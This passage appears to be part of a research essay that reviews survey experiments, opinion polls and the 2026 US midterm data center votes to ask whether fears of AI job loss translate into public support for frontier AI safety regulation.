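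At the end of the experiment, only 63% of participants correctly picked the main cause of the layoffs they had just read about. Inattention, a weakness in much of this literature, usually shrinks effects, so the true differences between causes may be larger than the measured ones.

For *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes* (2025), Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc surveyed about 3,500 American adults between December 2021 and January 2022. They asked participants to imagine that a local company was laying off 1,000 people because it was moving production abroad, replacing them with new technology, or going bankrupt. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that political leaders should prevent such layoffs. Compared with bankruptcy, new technology raised the demand for political action by 9 percentage points and offshoring raised it by 14.

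So Americans saw technological layoffs as a political matter even before ChatGPT, which counts against the idea that they regard machines as a force of nature. But the question doesn't mention a specific policy, and someone who wants politicians to prevent these layoffs could have in mind a tax on robots, subsidies for local firms, or tariffs.

Baccini and colleagues also asked what kind of leader would be best at preventing the layoffs. Offshoring made people about 5% more favorable to leaders who would ignore rules, use force or divide the country to help local people. Layoffs due to technology had no such effect. This is some reassurance that AI layoffs won't turn voters against democracy, although 1,000 imaginary layoffs in 2022 are a weak test. One explanation they consider is that offshoring, unlike automation, benefits an identifiable group of outsiders, the foreign workers.

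People harmed by machines may also withdraw from politics. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023), in *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, found that turnout in federal elections from 2000 to 2016 fell in counties more exposed to robots. Import competition cost people about as much income without reducing turnout. Based on a survey experiment, the researchers attribute the difference to people's beliefs about how effective a political response could be in each case. A voter who thinks politicians should stop machines from taking jobs, but can't, is hard to recruit for any kind of regulation.

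### 81 scenarios of AI and offshoring

In November 2023, Beatrice Magistro, Sophie Borwein and three other political scientists ran a survey experiment on generative AI with 6,000 Americans and Canadians. They published the academic results in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* and discussed the policy questions for general readers in *The Coming AI Backlash* (Foreign Affairs, 2025).

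The researchers wrote 81 scenarios describing how AI or offshoring affected prices and the number of jobs. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated a quarter of factory jobs and increased data science jobs by 25%. In another, prices and factory jobs stayed the same and a quarter of customer service jobs disappeared. Each person saw four randomly chosen scenarios, either all about AI or all about offshoring, and rated possible government responses from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support).

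In *The Coming AI Backlash*, retraining had the highest average support in both countries, at about 4 out of 5. Regulation of AI or offshoring (whichever the person had read about) came second, and higher social spending third. Limits on immigration averaged 3.4 and limits on trade 3.2. Among Republicans, limits on immigration averaged 4.0, higher than any other response, though immigrants had nothing to do with the jobs in the scenarios.

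The popularity of regulation is more favorable to the claim than Wu's results were. But "regulation of AI" is vague, and someone who has just read about layoffs probably takes it to mean rules about layoffs. The essay gives transparency in automated decisions, human oversight and liability as examples of regulation. A developer could comply with all three and still train a model that nobody can control.

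Magistro and colleagues found that, across all the scenarios, people were at least as sensitive to changes in prices as to changes in employment. It should therefore matter politically that so-so automation brings only small gains. If AI eliminates a quarter of customer service jobs without lowering prices, the public gets nothing in return, and the experiment suggests that people would take this into account. People also preferred AI to offshoring, Democrats especially.

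It is less clear how much voters would notice in practice. Halving the price of a phone is a huge benefit, but in the hypothetical call center with 500,000 customers, the cheaper system saved each customer $7 a year and the expensive one 50 cents. Voters who respond strongly to a 50% price cut in a survey may not notice the difference between those two systems on a bank statement.

Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez looked for groups of people who share a theory of what AI does. A sizable group believes that AI harms consumers and replaces workers rather than complementing their skills. People in this group are more likely to support policies that delay job loss than policies that help workers adapt. In Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*, Magistro, who works there, describes what seems to be the same division, between "complementers" and "substituters". She says substituters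 tend to be more conservative and to favor robot taxes and limits on immigration.

Substituters are close to the voters the political claim is about, people who think AI takes jobs and gives customers a worse deal. The survey apparently behind this work asked about product quality as well as prices and jobs, according to PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. But people weren't randomly assigned these beliefs, so distrust of business or of change in general could produce both the gloomy view of AI and the wish to delay it.

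### When people see AI do their own job

General stories about AI and personal ones seem to have different effects. The clearest personal example is a 2025 experiment by Anelli and co-authors, which Battiston and colleagues summarize. Workers watched a video of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The video changed their support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

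Of all the experiments on job loss, this one comes closest to showing that the threat of replacement makes people want rules on AI. But its video shows the model doing the task, so the result may not hold for AI that replaces workers badly. If people are moved by seeing that a machine can do their work, a chatbot that obviously can't would move them less, and so-so AI would be a poor basis for a political movement.

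Battiston and colleagues tested general stories about AI and automation on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. About 3,300 read nothing. The rest read a statement by a fictitious politician that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic politician predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. The researchers then asked everyone whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 64% of those who had read nothing said yes.

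| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

The pessimistic statement also made people 12 points more likely to give job losses as a reason for intervening. Most of the increase came from people who were optimistic at first, so the statement persuaded some people rather than only motivating those who already agreed.

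However, the demand for intervention was not very specific. When participants chose among particular policies, all three statements increased support for redistribution. Support for education and for tougher constraints on technology companies also rose by similar amounts across the statements, though these increases were only marginally significant. The optimistic statement about AI therefore increased support for regulation about as much as the pessimistic one. But readers of the pessimistic statement were clearly more favorable than readers of the optimistic one to a tax on robots, the remedy most closely tied to the complaint.

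The extra demand did not come with more willingness to act. Participants could choose one of three real petitions on Change.org. Only the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign, although the paper's title says that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people. The pessimistic statement left willingness to sign about the same. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign and about 3% did. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match actual signatures to the statements people had read, so the effect on real signatures is unknown.

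Around two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey, and the groups no longer differed in how much intervention they wanted. A short statement from an invented politician is a weak treatment, and in those two months Donald Trump won an election and Germany's government fell. Real layoffs happening every day might have lasting effects even if one statement doesn't. Still, the experiment makes it harder to argue that one vivid news story about AI layoffs will shift opinion for long.

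Information can also calm people. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, surveyed Americans and Germans and found that a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while only a quarter worried about their own prospects. Reading scientific evidence about the likely effects on the labor market reduced these concerns, by an amount that depended on people's prior beliefs. Companies and governments can also spread reassuring messages, and they have larger budgets than the people spreading alarming ones.

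### What people choose when they must choose

Nearly everyone says yes when a survey asks whether AI needs regulation, so researchers learn little from the answer. A conjoint experiment gets around this by making people choose. Researchers describe two options, each with several features picked at random, and ask which one the person prefers. After thousands of choices, they can calculate how often people choose an option with a given feature, averaged over the other features. People's choices may also show that they care about a feature even if they wouldn't admit it.

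Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation. Governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would be national or international.

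People favored safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, which means they chose about 56% of the proposals aimed at safety and 44% of those aimed at innovation. In roughly 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, which pulls both figures toward one half. Where the aims differed, people must have picked safety about 60% of the time. This preference was clear but not overwhelming, and about four times as large as the preference for governments over firms or for international over national rules.

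The gap between safety and innovation was about the same for the workplace as for policing and warfare. But in the workplace, people had no clear preference between government rules and rules written by technology firms. This casts some doubt on the idea that job loss will be the issue that makes the public demand government control of AI.

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that support for regulating AI didn't differ significantly by occupation, and suggest that worries about displacement are shared widely across jobs. They measured support with an ordinary survey question, asked before the conjoint, about whether AI requires regulation. The result could equally mean that fear for one's job has little to do with support for regulation. The statistical model also controls for how risky each person thinks AI is. If a translator wants regulation because losing work has convinced her that AI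 is dangerous, the model attributes her support to her view of the risk, not her occupation.

People who expected AI to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety over innovation, which is the closest these data come to showing spillover. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable also had a stronger preference for safety. The experiment randomized the proposals but not people's expectations, so it can't show that a personal threat produces the preference. In a proposal about the workplace, "safety against AI harms" could as easily mean protection from an unfair algorithm as protection from a system beyond human control.

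### Spillover between harms

Some critics of AI safety argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as bias. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or praised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. Every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

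The result removes one objection to raising both subjects together, since people evidently don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide between them. One subject could still crowd out the other where time is scarce. A legislature that spends its session on chatbots may never get to testing frontier models, even if its voters are worried about both.

The political claim requires spillover in the other direction, from immediate harm to support for rules about distant harm. None of these experiments tests whether a story about job loss or bad service raises support for frontier safety rules. Hoes and Gilardi come closest, since some of their participants read about immediate harms, but they measured concern, not support for particular laws. The experiments also don't vary how well the AI does the work it takes over. Magistro and colleagues varied prices and jobs, and Chaudoin and Mangini varied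 where the machines came from, but the machines in these stories simply replace people, with no information about whether customers can tell the difference.

### The experiment that would settle it

A suitable experiment would need four groups, each reading a news story of the same length. The bank's prices would stay the same in every version, because people react strongly to prices.

| Group | Story |
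| --- | --- |
| 1 | A bank moves its headquarters (no AI) |
| 2 | A chatbot replaces 200 call agents and solves problems as well as they did |
| 3 | A chatbot replaces 200 call agents and often fails to solve the problem |
| 4 | The same poor chatbot, but the bank moves the agents to other work at the same pay |

Comparing group 3 with group 1 gives the total effect of AI that replaces workers badly. Comparing it with group 2 gives the effect of the poor quality, and comparing it with group 4 gives the effect of the lost jobs. Without group 4, researchers couldn't tell anger about layoffs from anger about having to deal with a machine on the phone.

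After the story, everyone would rate three policies separately: a law letting the government test the most capable models and block their release, a law requiring notice of AI layoffs, and a moratorium on data centers. If the bad chatbot raised support for notice of layoffs by 7 points and support for blocking dangerous models by 2, the spillover would be a little under a third of the direct effect. Researchers would also ask how capable people think the most advanced AI is and how likely they think it is to escape human control. If both estimates fell along with support for testing, that would mean bad chatbots make it harder to win support for frontier safety.

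Some details could come from earlier studies. Borwein, Lee-Whiting and Magistro asked people in four countries whether a firm's decision to automate was fair, which might capture a reaction that policy questions miss. Battiston and colleagues made participants answer questions about the text correctly before continuing, which is sensible because more than 40% got at least one wrong at first. Support for regulation is already so high that a story may not be able to raise it much, so participants should also divide 100 points of a legislature's attention among the different laws, the economy, health care and crime. They should be able to send a real message to a representative, with a link that records which story they read. The researchers should ask everyone again two months later.

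To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points on a question that splits people roughly in half, the experiment would need about 4,400 people in each group, or 17,600 altogether. That is somewhat more than Lundgren and Tallberg recruited, but a research foundation or a safety organization could easily afford it. Repeating the experiment in a country without a large AI industry would also show whether people are more willing to restrict a chatbot when foreigners built it.

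## What opinion polls show about job fears and AI safety

Polls record the views of people who haven't just read a story chosen by a researcher, but they can't isolate causes the way an experiment can. In late September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults about AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think AI was moving too fast (76% against 54%), but supporters of both parties gave similar answers about human control and about workers.

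AP-NORC's summary gives only separate totals for protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, so it can't show whether people who want the first are especially keen on the second. If 80% of people rate each goal highly, at least 60% must rate both highly, and 64% would if the two opinions were unrelated. Only an overlap well above 64% would suggest that the two opinions are linked.

"Human control" can also mean different things. One person may want to stop powerful systems from acting against their overseers, while another wants a manager to check an algorithm's hiring decisions or a human to answer the phone at the bank. Some people clearly fear both job losses and dangerous AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), worried first about job losses, including losing his own job to self-driving trucks, and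 then brought up the killer robots of the film *Terminator*. He also thought there was nothing he could do to control AI.

People who say AI is moving too fast may be expressing a more general unease. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 57% of Americans said the world was moving too fast for them to keep up. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in the 2026 midterms, heard much the same from voters. He thought they were angry less about any one thing AI had done than about a world "spinning faster and less and less in their control" (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

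### How many people expect AI to cost jobs

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the latest in a survey series run with Bentley University, reports that 79% of US adults thought AI would reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025 and 75% before that. In the past year, the share who trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. But 40% already thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, when employers had replaced very few workers with chatbots, so pessimism about AI doesn't depend on visible layoffs.

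Young people's views have changed most. Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expected fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found a similar rise. In its survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 73% of people under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. These rises fit the payroll records, in which young workers in exposed occupations have fared worst. But Gallup also found a nine-point rise, to 84%, among people aged 45 to 59, and the payroll records show no such loss for older workers. People's expectations seem to depend on more than what has happened to workers like them.

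The wording of a question can inflate such figures, because people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them (agreement bias). Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026) is open to this bias. It asked 1,000 adults in May whether they agreed that "AI will cause widespread job losses for American workers" in the next ten years, and 68% agreed, 21% were neutral and 11% disagreed. Pew instead let people choose between more jobs, fewer jobs, not much difference and "not sure", and young adults still mostly chose fewer. So agreement bias can't be the main reason for Pew's result on jobs.

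Yes-or-no questions are a bigger problem when pollsters ask about motives. In mid-May, CBS News (2026) asked adults whether AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI for each of four purposes. Majorities said yes for all four: 78% for replacing human workers, 78% for giving the companies more power, 71% for scientific and medical advances, and 68% for making people's tasks easier. The gap of seven to ten points between the unflattering and flattering purposes is therefore more informative than the 78%.

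Fewer people fear for their own jobs. In a February and March survey reported in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 41% of employed adults were somewhat or very worried that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours. In a June Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. A question about the whole household naturally draws more worry than one about the respondent's own job. The Reuters/Ipsos result hardly varied by age, gender or education.

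In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of 18- to 34-year-olds believed that they or someone they knew had already lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. This could be true without mass layoffs. If AI had displaced one worker in 300, someone who knew 100 workers would have about a 28% chance of knowing one of them. But one in 300 would be roughly half a million Americans, about ten times the job cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2025. The gap probably exists both because the announced cuts miss some of the displacement and because young people blame AI for some losses with other causes.

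### Whether the people who fear for their jobs want more rules

The best data for this question come from Annenberg, because in the spring it asked the same 1,330 adults about their own jobs and about regulation. Its topline report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), breaks the answers down by age. The first column of figures below leaves out people who weren't working.

| Age | Workers worried about losing their job or hours to AI | Adults who think government has done too little to regulate AI |
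| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 33% | 70% |
| 30–49 | 48% | 57% |
| 50–64 | 40% | 65% |
| 65 and over | 31% | 73% |

In age groups where workers worry more about their jobs, a smaller share of adults want more regulation. If job fear were the main source of demand for rules, the pattern should be the opposite. But this comparison covers just four age groups, and only about a quarter of the people over 65 were working. The low level of worry among young workers may also be misleading, because young people who can't find a first job have no job to worry about losing.

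Worry and demand for rules do go together when results are split by party. Annenberg found that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried about their own work, while 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. But Republicans are usually warier of regulation in general, so the pattern could reflect party rather than fear. A fair test would compare worried and unworried workers of the same age and party. Annenberg collected the data needed for this, but its published tables show results only by party, AI use and age.

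General pessimism about AI predicts the view that the government has done too little better than any of these groupings does. Among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative, 83% held that view, compared with 57% of those who expected it to be equally positive and negative and 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. This pessimism could come from worry about jobs, children, privacy or power bills.

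Annenberg's second survey, in June and July, is a rough test of whether anger about data centers spreads to support for regulating AI in general. Opposition to building data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while the share who wanted more regulation rose only from 65% to 68%, a change that could easily be chance. Most respondents were in both surveys, so the result reflects people changing their minds rather than a different sample. Annenberg noted that the movement was concentrated in views on data centers near people's homes. If the anger does spread, it does so slowly. The survey had no question about frontier models, so it can't show any effect on support for frontier safety rules.

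Support is lower when pollsters ask specifically about the most advanced AI. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that just over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, well short of the eight in ten who wanted AI kept under human control. Part of the difference may be that supporting a ban is a stronger demand than calling something a priority.

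### What predicts support for legal rules

The most detailed analysis of data from outside the United States, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), reanalyzes a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023, before the European Union adopted its AI Act. It fits a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which answers help predict which others once the remaining answers are known.

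About 90% of the Germans surveyed wanted legal requirements for AI, which leaves little variation to explain. The strongest predictor of whether people wanted them was their opinion of the planned EU law, which accounted for 33% of the variation. Voting intention accounted for 13%, recent media exposure to AI for 12%, and the fear that AI would become uncontrollable for 0.4%. But this fear accounted for 88% of the variation in whether people thought the EU law was too strict, about right or too weak. Of those who strongly agreed that AI would become uncontrollable, 48% thought the law was too weak, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Fear of losing control therefore predicts how strict people want the rules to be much better than whether they want rules at all.

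Cremaschi and colleagues also looked at why people saw AI as a risk, or as both a risk and an opportunity, using reasons people gave in their own words. The survey team had coded these reasons, and the researchers grouped them into five themes, including job loss and loss of control. All five themes were closely connected in the network, and job loss was the main starting point of the connections. This comes closest to published evidence that the two fears are linked in the same people, but the diagram alone doesn't show whether someone who mentions jobs is more or less likely to mention control, and people who give only one reason would produce a negative link. "Loss of control" also covered losing personal freedom or autonomy to AI, which isn't what safety researchers mean by the term.

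In their seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulating AI rose with age, education, income and knowledge of AI, and was unrelated to whether people were on the left or the right. Semafor reported a poll by Ipsos and the liberal group Groundwork Collaborative in which four in ten American workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000. If fear for one's own job drove support for regulation, poorer people would probably want it more. But the two surveys covered different populations, and better-educated people may know more about what regulation could do.

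Lundgren and Tallberg also compared an elite group, people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, with everyone else. The elite group, which has the most influence over policy, preferred safety to innovation less strongly, but had a stronger preference for governments rather than technology firms to make the rules.

### What working-class voters want

Polls show that many working-class voters fear AI will take jobs, and that the policies they want are mostly about work and pay. Working Families Power, a progressive group, commissioned a survey of just over 2,500 working-class voters. According to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*, 73% worried that AI would lead to job losses in the United States, and 62% worried that it would affect them or people close to them. Free training or education for displaced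 workers had 84% support, and rules making companies share AI's productivity gains with their workers had 79%. The least popular proposal, a tax on large companies that replace workers with AI, had 69%.

Training also came first in the survey experiments on AI and offshoring. None of these policies from the Working Families Power poll would limit what AI developers can build. That may reflect the sponsor's choice of questions as much as voters' priorities, because respondents could only support policies the poll asked about.

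Some voters want to limit replacement itself. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from May 29 to June 3. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which The Argument's staff consider the two most exposed to AI. Voters may become more willing to restrict AI once replacement looks real. Or they may just value those jobs more, since software pays well and politicians of both parties praise factory work.

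### Strong opinions and few votes

In the same poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Most of those who thought extinction likely, 25% of all voters, didn't list AI. The remaining 2% or so make up roughly a third of the voters who did list it. Because the percentages are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from a sixth to a half, so it isn't clear that voters who list AI as a top issue are any more likely than other voters to expect extinction.

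Polls that ask only about AI give very different results. In a May *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026), 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% called it very urgent. But respondents can call any number of issues urgent, so these answers don't show how they rank AI against other issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues, although half of the voters thought it was moving too fast.

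The lowest figure comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said on a Newsweek webinar after the midterms that AI ranked last, at 1%, among the things that had driven people's votes. But when Cygnal asked the same respondents which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies, according to Mills.

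Newsweek's account of the 1% figure doesn't give the question's wording or the sample, and one firm's result could be off by a few points. But other polls point the same way. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about four in ten voters considered the economy the most important issue and about three in ten the state of democracy, leaving only about three in ten for all other issues combined.

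Polls that ask voters to choose from a list of issues could understate AI's influence, because someone who fears losing work to AI might choose "the economy". But most voters in the AP poll were concerned about gas prices and the cost of groceries, which have little to do with AI. When local ballot measures concerned data centers, voters nearly always chose to restrict them. A ballot measure lets people vote on a single issue, while voters choosing a candidate have to weigh AI against other concerns, such as food prices.

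How much people care about an issue can change faster than their opinion on it. Gizmodo reported a ranking in which AI came 29th of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, compares AI with abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular beforehand, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Court overturned it. If the comparison holds, a sudden, visible harm would move votes much more than a gradual fall in hiring.

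If AI does become more important to voters, neither party starts with a clear advantage on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party would do a good job. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI. Annenberg also found that AI regulation divided Democrats and Republicans less than the other issues it tested. When the center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled each issue better than Trump, the gap between them was 65 points on AI regulation, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. A 65-point gap is still very large, and it could grow if one party adopts the cause.

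### Polls that advocates pay for, and questions that mix jobs with safety

Many polls on AI come from organizations that want a particular result. Alex Bores, whom the AI industry opposed in his failed run for Congress, launched the group that commissioned the poll ranking AI 13th of 13. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) describes the institute's own survey of 3,969 likely voters in eight states. The institute says it aims to educate people about the urgent need for public oversight of AI to reduce catastrophic risks.

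Sponsored polls can still be accurate, but sponsors usually influence the results by choosing the questions and deciding which answers to publicize. Results that embarrass a sponsor therefore deserve more trust than results that please it, which makes the finding that AI came last in the Bores group's poll fairly credible. The AI Policy Institute also publishes its full results, so readers can check the wording of its questions.

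Other questions combine jobs and safety, so the answers don't show which one respondents care about. In an Ipsos poll described by techyes (2026), more than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats agreed that the government should regulate AI for economic stability and public safety. A person who cares only about layoffs and a person who cares only about dangerous models would both say yes. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought the government wasn't taking the "risks of AI" seriously enough, a phrase that could also refer to either concern.

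Open questions let people choose the subject themselves. In March and April, Slingshot Strategies (2026) recorded 1,087 adults' spoken answers to such questions. The most common worries it lists are lack of regulation, job loss and misinformation. Loss of control over AI isn't on that list, though some people who complained about a lack of regulation may have had it in mind.

### Does bad service make AI look dangerous or overhyped?

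No major poll appears to have asked people about a bad experience with an AI service and then about the dangers of advanced AI.

The German data are the closest substitute. Among people who strongly disagreed that AI would make everyday life easier, 64% strongly agreed that it would become uncontrollable, compared with 23% of those who strongly agreed that it would make life easier. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people who found AI useless dismissed it as overhyped, and it suggests that a poor opinion of AI's usefulness and a fear of its power can come from the same general dislike. But the question was about future convenience, and people who expect a highly capable AI to take their jobs could also disagree that it will make life easier.

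Annenberg's breakdown by AI use shows a similar pattern. In the summer survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Heavy users were also somewhat less likely to think the government had done too little (63% against 71%). But 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users expected a negative effect on jobs. Familiarity with AI goes with a better opinion of it in general, but apparently doesn't ease worry about jobs. Using AI may not be what improves people's opinion of it, since people who dislike AI use it less. Some people may also not count dealing with a bank's voice bot as using AI.

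Gallup asked in 2023 and again in 2026 how AI compares with people at several tasks. On every task included in both years, Americans still thought AI did worse. They also expected it to reduce the number of jobs, so they evidently don't think a machine has to be better than a worker to replace one. Their opinion of AI's ability has improved, though. The share who think it drives worse than a person fell by seven points, and the share who think it gives worse medical advice fell by five. Trust in businesses' use of AI was also somewhat higher in 2026 than in 2023, despite a dip in the last year, but the survey can't show whether the better opinion of AI's ability and the rise in trust are causally linked.

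People may also want a human involved even when the machine is better. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 3% wanted to rely on the AI alone, 14% preferred a human alone, and 81% wanted both. If customers feel the same about banks and insurers, a chatbot that worked well would end some of the complaints about AI service, but many customers would still want a person involved.

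## Elections and legislation in 2025 and 2026

On November 3, 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, voters decided 41 local ballot contests about data centers, and the side opposing development won 40. These votes are better evidence of what people want than polls in which respondents say AI needs restraint, because a town that votes to keep out a data center may give up tax revenue and construction jobs.

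### The data center votes

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, reports that voters in these contests approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They defeated 13 measures that favored data centers, such as four that would have rezoned residential land in Wilmington, Ohio, for industry. The one exception to this opposition was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Six earlier votes in 2026 had also gone against data centers.

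Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests and Illinois seven, and nine of the 41 were only advisory. Measures like these also tend to reach the ballot where residents are already fighting a project, so the results don't show how the whole country would vote. But opinion in the Ohio towns was probably not unusual for the state. A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

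The text of the measures suggests what voters objected to. Four Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Grove City now requires voter approval for any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A steel mill exceeding any of these limits would also need approval, and the measures treat data centers that stream films the same as those that train frontier models. The limits match the complaints Trapnell reports about electricity, water, land and noise. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds local control to these complaints.

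Fear for jobs may still have contributed. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor on the Newsweek panel that Mills reported, thought the complaints about power and water were rational. But he also thought that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centers, and that executives' public warnings about job losses had made those anxieties worse. In focus groups, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan heard people call data centers "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". That is a complaint about how few people data centers employ, rather than about AI replacing workers elsewhere.

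Persily saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted on data centers, so the measures didn't pass merely because it was a good night for Democrats. Voters seem to have been motivated mainly by electricity bills and land use, then by distrust of technology companies, and then by job loss, though nobody has surveyed these towns in a way that would separate these motives.

The direct effect on frontier safety is small. A 25-megawatt limit excludes the largest training sites, because it allows only about 17,000 AI chips (at about 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling), far fewer than developers now use to train their largest models. But a developer that one town turns away can build in another, and Ohio already has more than 200 data centers operating. Only statewide or national limits would be likely to slow the training of frontier models, and even those would not require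 anyone to test the models.

### Advertisements about state AI laws

In late October the Democratic group Tomorrow Together launched a $4 million advertising campaign against four Republican House members in swing districts in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. The ads criticized the four for voting in May 2025 for a budget bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI (Curi, 2026, *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*), and did not directly concern layoffs or data centers. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium, and its chief sponsor, Ted Cruz of Texas, voted with the majority.

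The Senate's vote against the moratorium probably did more for frontier safety rules than anything that happened in the midterms. California enacted a frontier safety law less than three months later, and New York followed in December 2025. The moratorium would probably have stopped the states from enforcing either law. But few of the people who defeated it were thinking about frontier models. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the Republican opposition, talked mostly about protecting children and musicians from technology companies, and state officials of both parties wanted to keep their own powers.

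So a coalition that mostly cared about other harms from AI kept states free to pass frontier AI rules. This is the clearest case of spillover in the political record. But the coalition consisted of senators and state officials, who were united more by distrust of technology companies than by concern about job loss. They also succeeded by blocking a federal law. Writing one would be harder, because they would have to agree on what it should do.

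Tomorrow Together based its advertisements on surveys it had commissioned in the four districts. Voters there were more concerned about attempts to block state AI rules than about data centers, and they trusted Democrats over Republicans to hold AI executives accountable by seven to ten points. The surveys also found broad support for making data centers cover utility costs, making AI companies liable for harm and protecting consumers. Tomorrow Together had a strong incentive to ask questions that favored its planned advertisements, so a neutral pollster would need to confirm that voters were more concerned about attempts to block state rules than about data centers.

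The group's candidates won all six races in which it spent money, according to *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risks. But Democrats did well nearly everywhere, winning control of Congress and gaining a net 262 seats in state legislatures by Ballotpedia's count two days after the election. The same national swing helped all six candidates, so their wins are closer to one piece of evidence than to six independent ones.

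Hiscott and Hendrycks say it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results. They cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though larger shares named corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The 56% is far above the 1% in Buchanan's polling, probably because voters could call several issues major factors.

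### What the industry's money bought

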